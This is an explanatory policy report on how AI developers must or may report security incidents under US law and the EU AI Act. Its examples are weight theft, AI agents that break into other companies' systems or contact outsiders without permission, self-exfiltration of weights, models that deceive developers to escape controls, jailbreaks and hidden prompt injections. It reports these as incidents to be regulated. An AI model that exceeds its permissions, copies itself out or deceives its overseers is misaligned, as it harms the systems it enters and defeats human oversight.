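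The latest public news of the system comes from the force's November 12 meeting. Michael spoke there about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to an administration spokesperson quoted by CNA. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relays Bloomberg's report that he was working on the protocols with the AI companies. Officials at the meeting also urged agencies to limit companies' liability for a year, which suggests they no longer expected the October warning to be enough.

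By early December there was still no published form, deadline or address. Nor had the force said whether Michael's system would replace the existing routes or give a developer with a breach one more office to call. A single intake that passed each report to the FBI, CISA, the NSA and CAISSI would save companies a good deal of trouble, but those agencies would have to trust the Pentagon to send them everything they needed.

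### The Key Practices

The document that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued on October 16, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, contains ten voluntary practices, the last three of which deal with reporting. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA said the guidance was particularly meant for unreleased agents that run with reduced safeguards.

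An agent can cause a control incident by breaking implicit limits as well as explicit ones, so using a government website can count even if the developer never told the model to stay off it. According to National Law Review, the agencies also give examples outside hacking, such as an agent moving physical machinery without permission, contacting outsiders or making a payment. The visa applications and the police tip would both qualify as unauthorised contact with outsiders, even though no system was compromised.

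A developer can also report a "control near-miss", an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident. Hoefer supports reporting near-misses, arguing that they can reveal recurring weaknesses, whereas an accident shows what failed once. But agents in training constantly run into the limits of their permissions, and an agency with CAISSI's budget could not read a report on every attempt.

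The eighth practice is that the developer should notify the people whose systems the agent touched and give their security staff timelines and transcripts. Anthropic is not known to have given that much to the targets of the 2025 campaign. Such notice and records would have helped Hugging Face more in July than anything a federal agency could have told it. The ninth practice covers required and voluntary reports to government, and the tenth is to disclose publicly, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

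A developer can report that much only if it has kept the evidence, so the document calls for keeping model weights, a record of actions that the system blocked, and time-stamped logs that the agent can't alter. It also calls for people to verify the key facts and recommends a cross-check by models from a different family. These measures should help with detection as well as reporting, and late detection was the larger problem in the cases Anthropic disclosed.

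Developers can share records of their own test agents more freely than evidence about customers. The Stored Communications Act protects users' conversations, but a test agent working inside the company usually has no such user, so the developer can hand over the full transcript of what it did. If the agent enters somebody else's account, the developer may need to be more careful about sharing the files it takes.

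### Whether a foreign intrusion counts

If hackers working for a foreign intelligence service break into a developer and copy the weights of its newest model, the theft is an ordinary cybersecurity incident under the Key Practices, not a control incident, because the AI agent did nothing wrong. The document adds nothing to any duties the developer already has to CISA and law enforcement.

It is harder to tell whether the October 9 statement covers a theft of weights. Such a theft is literally an "incident involving" a model, but the force wrote the statement about a model that had misused other people's systems, and the remedies it lists are for those people. A company's lawyer could argue either way, and because there is no penalty, the company may not seek legal advice. Michael's system should cover the theft, since its stated scope includes breaches and hacks.

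State-linked account abuse fits even less well. The operators of the 2025 campaign had jailbroken Claude, so Anthropic would presumably report them under Michael's system. But the Iranian user who gathered public information on US warships, and the people in China who had ChatGPT write complaints about electricity bills, may simply have asked for help and received it. Neither case is a breach, a hack or, as far as the published accounts show, a jailbreak. "Other issues" might cover them, but the Key Practices exclude them altogether because somebody instructed the model.

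That exclusion causes a more awkward problem when a foreign state turns a developer's own test agent against it. An intelligence service could hide instructions on a web page that the agent was likely to read, or tamper with the model during training so that it later misbehaved. The agencies would not treat the agent's resulting behavior as primarily a control incident. TechRadar's columnist reasonably counts this among the document's blind spots, but the agencies also sensibly separate attacks from malfunctions because the two need different repairs.

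An intrusion by an AI agent acting on its own looks at first like one that somebody directed. The developer sees an agent somewhere it should not be and may need weeks to discover whether anybody sent it there. Hugging Face had the same difficulty as the target of an intrusion in July. If a developer waits for the answer before choosing whom to tell, the FBI and the NSA, the agencies best able to identify a foreign intelligence service, will hear last. It would do better to send all the agencies the same early notice and correct it later.

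No agency published comparable guidance that autumn on what a developer should do if a foreign state stole its weights. Unless a particular statute required it to report the theft, a company that discovered one in December 2026 would be about as free as OpenAI was in 2023 to decide whether to call the FBI.

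## Which laws require a report

American law does not generally require the victim of a crime to report it. Hiding a felony can be a crime, but courts have required some active step to conceal it, and a company that fixes the security flaw and tells nobody has probably not taken such a step.

Some laws and contracts require a report, and an invented case makes them easier to compare. Suppose that in December 2026 hackers working for a foreign state copy the weights of an American company's best model. The company trains its models in California and is not publicly traded. It sells the model to businesses and federal agencies, and in Europe, where it has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers. The hackers take no personal data and nobody is hurt. Within a day the company's security staff are fairly sure what happened, though not who did it.

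The company would probably have to notify only one authority, the European Commission's AI Office. No American statute in force that month clearly requires it to notify the federal government or any state.

### CIRCIA and its missing rule

The closest fit in American law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA. Once CISA's rule takes effect, the Act will require covered companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Congress left CISA to decide which companies and incidents the Act covers.

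CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024. It missed a statutory deadline in October 2025 and a target of May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). It then missed another target in September and sent the final version to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The text was still not public on December 1. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *2027 Privacy And Data Security Horizon Scan* (2026), the rule will probably be published around the turn of the year and take effect at least 60 days later.

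A developer that discovers a theft in December 2026 therefore doesn't have to report it under CIRCIA. It can still report the theft through CISA's voluntary form, to which the agency added questions about insiders, malware and the attacker's techniques on November 9.

CISA's proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), is the best guide to what will change in 2027. Information technology is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, though AI is not. The proposal covers any company in these sectors that is too big to count as a small business. It also covers companies of any size that meet any of a list of criteria, such as knowingly providing information technology to the federal government. The invented company would be covered on that ground alone, because it sells its model to federal agencies.

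That matters because industry groups have criticized the size test. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that many speakers at public meetings in June 2026 asked CISA to drop the test, and that the agency did not commit to dropping or keeping it. Without the test, large developers with federal customers would probably still have to report, but a start-up with a very good model and no government business might not.

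The proposal covers any incident that causes a "substantial loss of confidentiality", though it does not mention model weights. CISA's examples of incidents that would probably count include the deliberate removal of sensitive data by "unauthorized downloading to a flash drive or online storage account", which is close to what Linwei Ding did at Google. An AI developer would probably consider its weights its most sensitive data, so the hypothetical theft would almost certainly qualify.

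The 72 hours run from the moment the company reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred. It does not need to be certain of the cause or know who was responsible, and it must send corrections as it learns more. Under such a rule, OpenAI's executives could not have used their belief in 2023 that the hacker was a private individual as a reason not to report. Calling the FBI would not satisfy CISA either. A report to another federal agency would be enough only if that agency had a formal agreement with CISA and collected similar information on a similar schedule. The 2024 proposal did not identify any existing requirement that would meet those conditions.

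Companies would also have to keep their logs and other records for at least two years after their last required report. If CISA learned of an unreported incident, it could ask the company about it and then issue a subpoena as little as 72 hours later. Under these rules, an investigator who read about OpenAI's 2023 breach in the Times could have asked for the logs and would have had a reasonable chance of finding them.

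CIRCIA reports would not become public. They are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, but agencies could use them to warn others or to investigate espionage and trade-secret theft.

### Duties that come with government contracts

A contract can require a report before CIRCIA does. Cleared defence contractors must report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. The standard contract clause mainly covers protected defence information and services that the military urgently depends on. The weights of a commercial model are the company's own property and would not usually count as defence information. Whether a company had to report their theft could therefore depend on whether the hackers had also reached a system holding such information, or whether the military depended on the model in its operations.

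In June 2026 the government proposed similar reporting requirements for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information for civilian agencies. McDermott Will & Schulte wrote that the responsible council hoped to finish the rule by the end of the year. The rule would raise the same question about which systems the hackers had reached.

### What a listed company must tell investors

A company with listed shares must separately disclose any material cybersecurity incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must file the disclosure under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material.

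The invented company has no such duty because it is not listed. The rule already applies to Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, and will apply to any developer that lists its shares. Even before trading begins, a developer's prospectus might mislead investors if it described weight theft as a possibility when it had already happened.

The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but it may still need days to work out what the thieves took. The theft of a company's best model would very likely be material if the company sells little except access to that model. Alphabet's lawyers could more easily argue that the theft of Gemini was not material, because most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, which the theft would not obviously affect.

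Unlike a report to CISA, an 8-K is public as soon as the company files it, so the thieves can read it. The company has to describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. It does not have to name a suspect, and it may leave out technical details that would hinder its response.

The Attorney General can delay the filing if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary national-security cases a further 60. A theft by a foreign intelligence service is an obvious case where a delay might be granted, especially if investigators are still watching the thieves. Companies request a delay through the FBI, which wants to hear from them as soon as they decide that an incident is material. A listed developer that wants to keep a theft out of the news therefore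 has a strong reason to tell the government in confidence, even if no other law requires it.

The SEC's rule covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns. If thieves took a private developer's weights from a data centre run by a listed cloud company, the cloud company would have to decide whether the incident was material to its own business. A very large cloud company might well decide that it was not.

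### Data-breach laws

Every American state has a law requiring companies to tell people when someone steals their personal information. These laws usually define personal information as a list of items, such as a name together with a Social Security number, or an email address together with a password. Model weights are not on the lists. Large models can memorise fragments of their training text, which sometimes includes personal details. A lawyer could therefore argue that whoever copied the weights also copied those details, though this would stretch laws meant for customer databases.

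If the hackers also took user data, the laws would apply to some of it. California and New York both give companies 30 days to notify residents. In California, a company that notifies more than 500 residents must also send a sample of the notice to the state's attorney general, who publishes it. A sizable breach at a popular AI service would therefore become public within weeks.

If a chat log shows a named user asking about an illness, California law would treat those questions as medical information. A diplomat's questions about a negotiating position would probably not fall into any category the law covers, although they would be much more useful to a foreign intelligence service. The EU's data protection law is broader, covering any information about an identifiable person. It requires a company to report a breach to a data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely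 to put anyone at risk.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have laws specifically for developers of the most powerful models, and all three require reports of a "critical safety incident". California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The first item in its definition covers unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a model's weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Nobody has been hurt in the invented case, so no report is due.

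Another item in the definition covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The theft would not count, even though the stolen weights might well be worth over $1 billion, because this part of the law covers damage from something a model does, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack by itself. A fall in the company's market value would not count either, because the law expressly excludes loss of equity value.

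The requirement of death or injury works especially poorly for theft. If thieves used a stolen model to attack a hospital a year later and a patient died, the theft would then become reportable. But the developer can't monitor a stolen copy, so it may never learn that it has to report the theft.

Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Both deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, so an imminent threat does not by itself require a report. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office publishes only an anonymised summary each year.

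Even so, the state might hear about the hypothetical theft in other ways. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that members of the public can use the same reporting channel as developers. An outsider who came across the stolen model could therefore tell the office. SB 53 also forbids developers to make misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. The company could keep quiet about the theft, but it would have to be careful about repeating that its weights were safe.

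New York's RAISE Act came closer to covering the case. An earlier version listed theft of model weights and unauthorised access to them among its reportable incidents, according to National Law Review. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but it didn't have to have hurt anyone yet. Theft of a leading model's weights by a hostile government would have had a good chance of meeting that test, because the government could then run the model without any of the developer's safeguards.

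Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The amended definition covers theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Aligning the two laws spares companies from working with two definitions, but it also removed the only state reporting duty that would have applied to an ordinary espionage case.

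New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it would not apply to a theft discovered in December. From then on, a developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the duty applies whatever the developer's revenue, but only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. That should include any model that New Yorkers can use.

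The report can be very short. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists its contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The report need not include the network addresses or file hashes that would help anyone look for the thieves.

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), so it would not require a report of the invented theft either. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, wrote the article after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They point out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater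 risk of catastrophe, which does not describe human hackers copying a model's weights.

Arnold and Llerena argue that theft of a model should be reportable even when it has harmed nobody. Their main reason is that governments want reports so they can judge how dangerous an event was, so requiring proof of danger first makes little sense. The usual objection to broad reporting laws, that agencies will receive too many trivial reports, has much less force here because only a few companies have weights of this kind and nobody expects frequent thefts. Companies have made the same objection to CIRCIA with some justification, since CISA expects that rule to cover about 316,000 organisations.

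Even under a broader state law, reports would go to an emergency management office in Sacramento or a financial regulator in New York, and neither has the means to pursue a foreign intelligence service. Arnold and Llerena want states to pass what they learn to the federal government, and complain that some state laws restrict what agencies may share from companies' assessments of the models they use internally. SB 53 lets California's office share incident reports with federal agencies, but only those it receives.

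### The European Union's five days

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It does not mention theft of model weights, and a company could argue that copying weights harms no property because the company still has the originals.

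The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, leaves much less room for that argument. It sets deadlines for a first report, depending on what the model was involved in:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights";
- ten days for a death;
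- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

"Self-exfiltration" means a model copying itself out of its developer's systems, and the text in brackets extends the rule to theft by people. The rule applies even if nobody was hurt, so the invented company would have five days from learning of the theft to send the AI Office a first report. It would also have to send updates at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

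The Code binds only companies that sign it, although the Act applies to all of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these deadlines, and Meta refused to sign any of it. If someone stole Meta's weights, its lawyers could rely on the Act's narrower definition. A signatory's lawyers could also point out that a voluntary code cannot change a statute, but that would be an uncomfortable argument to make to the Commission, which has had the power to enforce these parts of the Act since August 2026.

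It is less clear whether the Act requires a report when the stolen model has not been released. The Act regulates models that companies put on the European market. A developer may use its best model internally for months before releasing it, and a model it never means to sell in Europe could fall outside the Act.

The AI Office must keep the reports confidential. Article 78(5) of the Act, which Arnold and Llerena cite, lets it share them with other countries if a confidentiality agreement is in place. An American agency could therefore first learn from the AI Office that someone had stolen an American model.

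### Changing one fact at a time

The table shows how the duties change if one fact in the case is different. The CIRCIA column uses the 2024 proposal, so it describes what may apply in 2027. The state AI laws column treats RAISE as already in force.

| Change to the case | CIRCIA, as proposed | SEC | State data-breach laws | SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | EU Code, for signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
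| None: theft of weights from an unlisted company | Yes, within 72 hours | No | No | No | Yes, within 5 days |
| The hackers also take user data | Yes, within 72 hours | No | Yes, for certain kinds of data; 30 days in California and New York | No | Yes, within 5 days, plus 72 hours under data protection law |
| The company is listed | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, 4 business days after finding it material | No | No | Yes, within 5 days |
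| The attempt fails | Probably not | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Account abuse instead of theft | Not for the developer | No | No | Only if it causes death or damage on a very large scale | Possibly, within 5 days |

The deadlines would fall on different days. Suppose a listed developer discovers the theft on a Monday morning and decides on Wednesday that it is material. Its report to CISA would be due by Thursday morning and its report to the AI Office by Saturday. It would have to tell investors by the following Tuesday, unless the Attorney General agreed to a delay. CISA would have about five days' notice before the news became public, long enough to warn other developers privately.

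#### When the attempt fails

CISA reads the Act as covering only incidents with an actual impact. For example, it says the Act would probably not cover malware that security software quarantines before it can run, or a stolen password that is useless without a second check. The emails that SweetSpecter sent to OpenAI's staff in 2024 would probably not be covered either, at least those that OpenAI's filters blocked.

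An attack can still be reportable if the intruder takes something other than the model weights. Under the proposal, the design details stolen from OpenAI in 2023 would probably count as sensitive data, though CISA says incidents involving less data, or less sensitive data, are less likely to qualify.

Whether CIRCIA requires a report also depends on how the intruder got in. Unauthorised access by itself must be reported only if it came through a cloud company, another outside provider that manages or hosts data, or a compromised supplier. A spy who broke directly into a developer's network, looked around and left might not trigger a report, but one who did the same through a hacked cloud provider would. The forum members who reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had help from someone at a contractor, so Anthropic might have had to report the intrusion, depending on what the contractor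 did for the company.

Leaving out failed attempts keeps CISA from being overwhelmed by reports about phishing emails, but the agency may not hear about an attacker who fails at one developer before trying the next. CISA says it welcomes voluntary reports of such attempts.

#### When the spies are customers

State hackers who sign up for ordinary accounts have not broken into the developer's systems, so CIRCIA would not require the developer to report them, though it might require their victims to. The targets of the 2025 campaign included banks and chemical manufacturers, and the proposal covers many companies in both industries. A warning from Anthropic could give a target reason to believe that someone had taken its data, and the target would then have 72 hours to report to CISA. Without such a warning, CISA might not hear from the companies whose networks held the evidence.

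The EU Code may go further, because its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches also covers cyberattacks involving a signatory's model. On that reading, Anthropic would have had to report the 2025 campaign to the AI Office once it saw that Claude had helped hackers break into other organisations. Anthropic had signed the Code that summer, though the Commission could not yet enforce these duties. It has not said whether the AI Office was among the "relevant authorities" it notified.

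None of the laws in the table would normally require a report about the Iranian user who compiled handbooks on American warships or the Chinese accounts that complained about electricity bills. Most of what the developers have published about state-linked users is information no law required them to share with anyone.

### Laws still to come

Australia decided in November 2026 to legislate on reporting by AI developers. The decision followed OpenAI's late report about Medicare data, so the law will presumably start with incidents that models cause. Whether it also covers the theft of a model will depend on how it defines an incident. California's definition excludes ordinary theft because of its wording about death and injury.

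In the United States, Congress has not passed a law saying how developers should report AI incidents, what counts as one or who should investigate, according to Axios. The Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure in October but cited no statute that requires it. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would require developers of the most advanced models to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over information about those models on request. An official could use that power to ask about a theft, but would first have to suspect that one had happened. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

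Arnold and Llerena propose a design for a future law that would suit the invented case fairly well. When a full report would distract a company from dealing with an incident, the company would send a brief notice first and the details later. An agency could adjust the list of reportable events as it learned which ones mattered. That would avoid a problem with the state laws, whose drafters had to guess in advance which incidents would be worth hearing about.

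The final CIRCIA rule could largely cover theft of model weights, though, without a new statute. It already sets a deadline for reports, keeps them confidential and sends them to an agency that can warn other companies. CISA would mainly have to keep developers with federal customers within the rule's scope, and could remove any remaining doubt by listing model weights among the rule's examples of sensitive data.

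## Legal and commercial costs of reporting

A company that discovers a theft of its model weights and has no legal duty to report it will probably ask its lawyers about the risks of reporting it voluntarily. The report would record that the company's defences failed, when the company found out and what it did next. Although the government may well be sympathetic, regulators, customers and anyone suing the company would also want that information.

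The cost of reporting depends on the event. A developer that reports an intrusion is the victim of a crime, whereas one that reports a break-in by its own agent may be liable for it. A developer that reports state-linked account abuse can usually take credit for catching it, which may be why OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish far more of those cases than intrusions.

### From the FBI to a regulator

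The FBI doesn't punish companies for weak security, but other agencies can. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and for about two decades it has treated poor data security as one of them. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can negotiate an order requiring outside security audits for 20 years.

The SEC can pursue a listed company that misleads investors about its security. In 2020 it emerged that Russian state hackers had hidden a back door in software made by SolarWinds, which gave them access to its customers' networks. The SEC sued the company and its head of security in October 2023. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, by which time the head of security had been a defendant for two years. The suit concerned what SolarWinds had told investors, not anything it had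 told the FBI, but it may still make heads of security reluctant to put bad news in writing.

A regulator can obtain a company's report to the FBI if the FBI shares it, or if the regulator hears of the incident elsewhere and demands the company's copy. The Justice Department's AI task force, which includes the FBI, organises both civil and criminal enforcement. National Law Review advises companies to prepare for subpoenas about their safeguards and to improve their procedures for escalating and documenting incidents. The Super Intelligence Force has a similar mix of jobs. At its first meeting it set up three subcommittees, including one on incident reporting and one on law enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026). Even if officials have no wish to punish the victims of hackers, a cautious lawyer will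 notice that the people who collect reports attend the same meetings as the people who bring cases.

Some evidence suggests that reporting helps a company with regulators. In 2015 an FTC official wrote on the agency's blog that the FTC would probably look more favourably on a company that had reported a breach to law enforcement and cooperated. The post doesn't bind the present commission, and it didn't promise that the FTC would take no action against such a company.

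### What followed the 2026 disclosures

On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, the disclosure can't have prompted the investigation, but it could still have increased OpenAI's legal risk. Officials who were already asking about the safety of its products now had a detailed account of a failure and could demand the documents behind it. By early October the FTC was preparing for legal action over product safety, according to Bloomberg's reporting as relayed by Shorouk News.

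Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry is better evidence that disclosure can hurt a company, because he opened it in September over the Hugging Face breach. A Senate inquiry can't fine a company, but it can obtain and publish internal documents, which people suing the company can then use. OpenAI could hardly have avoided scrutiny by keeping quiet, though. Hugging Face had already published its own account and gone to the police, so someone would probably have eventually traced the attack to OpenAI and asked why it had said nothing.

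Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, finds it hard to keep track of all the lawsuits and investigations under way by October. Some have little to do with incident reports. For example, Iowa's attorney general announced the first lawsuit he cites as a case about OpenAI deceiving parents. Dempsey also cites a count of tens of thousands of incidents of misbehaviour by the leading developers' models, far more than the 30 or so that a security executive had counted in the developers' public disclosures. The two counts must be based on very different definitions. A company that reports every near-miss risks headlines about a very large number of incidents, which would make it look less safe than a rival that reports only serious cases.

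None of these inquiries is known to have begun with a developer confidentially telling the FBI that a foreign state had broken in. They show that publicly describing a model's misbehaviour attracts attention, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen to a company that quietly reported a theft.

### Lawsuits and discovery

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. A report to the government is useful to plaintiffs because it gives dates, causes and affected systems, and sometimes the company's own opinion of what it should have fixed. Plaintiffs could get most of the facts from logs and emails instead, but they would first have to know there had been an incident.

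Legal experts cited in *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026) say that after a single attack by an AI agent, plaintiffs could sue the company that made the agent, the company that deployed it or the company it broke into. An AI developer could be any of the three. OpenAI made and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Hugging Face might be liable to users for any data it lost.

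One company's disclosure can also raise the standard other companies are held to. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that people will come to see attacks by AI agents as a foreseeable risk and will expect companies that use such agents to have reasonable protections. A company's own reports can also raise the standard it is held to later, because once it has reported an attempted theft of its model weights, it can't easily claim that a later, successful theft was unforeseeable.

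Stolen weights would probably lead to fewer lawsuits than stolen customer records. *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, 2014) examined more than 230 federal lawsuits over breaches between 2000 and 2010. The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times greater when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when the company had offered them free credit monitoring. Weights contain no card numbers, so their theft leaves no large group of consumers with an obvious loss. The more likely plaintiffs are investors and, later, perhaps the victims of someone using the stolen model.

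### Losing legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice, and a related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. After a breach, companies often have their lawyers hire the technical investigators in the hope that these rules will cover the findings. Showing the findings to the FBI can weaken that protection.

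In 2017 suspected state hackers broke into Clark Hill, an American law firm that represented the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui, and his confidential information appeared online. Guo sued the firm and asked for a security company's report on the breach. Clark Hill said the report was protected from disclosure. In January 2021 a federal judge in Washington ordered the firm to hand it over, finding that the firm would have needed such a report even without a lawsuit. He based this partly on the fact that Clark Hill had shared the report with the FBI.

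Most federal appeals courts hold that a company that shows a privileged document to the government can no longer withhold it from private plaintiffs. Congressional committees maintain that they do not have to honour attorney-client privilege at all.

A company can avoid much of this risk by giving the FBI facts but not its lawyers' assessment. Network addresses, login times and malware samples were never privileged, and investigators need them more than an opinion on whether the company was negligent. The remaining drawback is mainly delay, since lawyers will want to read every draft while the attackers may still be in the network.

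### Customers and investors

Business contracts often require a supplier to tell customers within days about security incidents that affect their data. A report to the FBI doesn't normally trigger such a clause, but it does show that the company knew about the incident by that date. A customer told three weeks later could use the report to argue that the notice was late. Contracts may also restrict what a supplier can do with a customer's data, so a developer that wants to give the authorities logs from a hijacked account has to check the contract as well as the Stored Communications Act.

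Customers may soon ask AI developers for tougher contract terms. At a Reuters conference in December 2026, the chief executive of Kraft Heinz called for "a much heavier dose of responsibility" from companies that create AI models, though he was unsure who should pay for attacks. Carol Tomé of UPS wanted accountability and responsibility to match but thought that who should pay would depend on the situation. Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, avoided committing AI companies to pay, comparing the question to whether computer makers should be liable for misuse of their machines. A developer that accepted liability for attacks in its contracts would have another reason to worry about what its incident reports revealed.

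Investors and buyers ask about past breaches too. In 2014 hackers working with Russian intelligence officers stole data on 500 million Yahoo accounts. Yahoo's security team knew that year, and the company consulted law enforcement about 26 targeted users. It told the public only in September 2016, after it had agreed to sell its main business to Verizon. Verizon cut the price by $350 million, or about 7 per cent, partly because of a second breach that became public that December. In 2018 the SEC fined what remained of Yahoo $35 million for misleading investors. Consulting law enforcement about some users had not met Yahoo's obligations to investors and others. An AI developer preparing to sell shares would face the same questions, and more would be at stake if someone had copied the model that was its main asset.

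Stock-market studies suggest that the average loss is smaller. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) compared share prices around the announcement of an attack with what market movements would have predicted. Shares fell by about 1 per cent over three days when attackers had taken customers' financial information, and the effect was small otherwise. These results may not apply to a developer that has lost only its weights, because few companies in such studies sell a product that a thief can copy whole.

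*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that listed companies disclosed themselves with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7 per cent after a disclosed attack, and by about 3.6 per cent in the month when outsiders discovered a withheld one. Some of the difference may be a punishment for hiding the attack. Amir, Levi and Livne's explanation is that managers withhold the more serious attacks, which would have hurt the share price more in any case. They estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors already think there is about a 40 per cent chance that one has happened.

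Their method can't count attacks that nobody discovered. The FBI once did something similar by secretly spending about seven months inside the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, where it could see whom the gang had attacked. In January 2023 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20 per cent of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement. This is unusually good evidence because it comes from the attackers' records rather than a survey. But it covers only one gang, and ransomware victims can't fail to notice the attack, whereas victims of espionage may not know they have anything to report.

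### A simple model of the decision

The costs can be put into a small model, with invented numbers. Suppose that reporting an intrusion costs a company R and brings government help worth G. If the company stays silent, there is a probability q that the incident comes out anyway. It then pays R plus a penalty P for having concealed the incident. Reporting costs R − G overall, while silence costs q(R + P) on average, so a company that cares only about its own costs reports when

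q > (R − G) / (R + P).

With R = 100, G = 10 and P = 50, the threshold is 90/150, or 0.60, so the company reports only if it thinks the probability of exposure is above 60%. The table shows how legal relief would change the threshold. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Policy | Cost if it reports (R) | Basic cost if exposed | Concealment penalty (P) | Reports if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
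| No relief | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Relief for every company | 60 | 60 | 50 | 0.45 |
| Relief only for companies that report | 60 | 100 | 50 | 0.33 |
| Relief for every company, and a weaker penalty | 60 | 60 | 10 | 0.71 |

Relief that depends on reporting works better than general relief because companies that stay silent face the same consequences as before. If officials who have promised general relief also become less willing to punish concealment, and P falls below about 23, fewer companies will report than with no relief at all.

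For espionage, q may be much lower than any threshold in the table, because spies, unlike ransomware gangs, don't advertise their thefts. If a company thought its chance of exposure was only 10 per cent, relief for companies that report would have to cut R from 100 to below 25 to make reporting cheaper than staying silent. Without that relief, the company would need a legal duty, a larger penalty, much more useful help, or staff who thought reporting was right.

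Individuals as well as companies can be penalized for concealing a breach. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach at the company. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign nondisclosure agreements. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony, and he received three years' probation. Uber had already paid $148 million to settle with the states. If one of the AI developers now under FTC investigation hid a theft while answering the agency's questions about security, it could face a much larger penalty than a developer not under investigation, because it could also be accused of obstruction. The FTC inquiry may therefore increase the risks of both reporting a theft and hiding one.

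The model leaves out a good deal:

- It treats a confidential report and a public one as equally costly, though the confidential report should cost much less unless it leaks.
- Companies don't know R, P or q, and a manager who may lose a job over the incident will weigh them differently from the shareholders.
- A company can delay instead of choosing once between reporting and silence.
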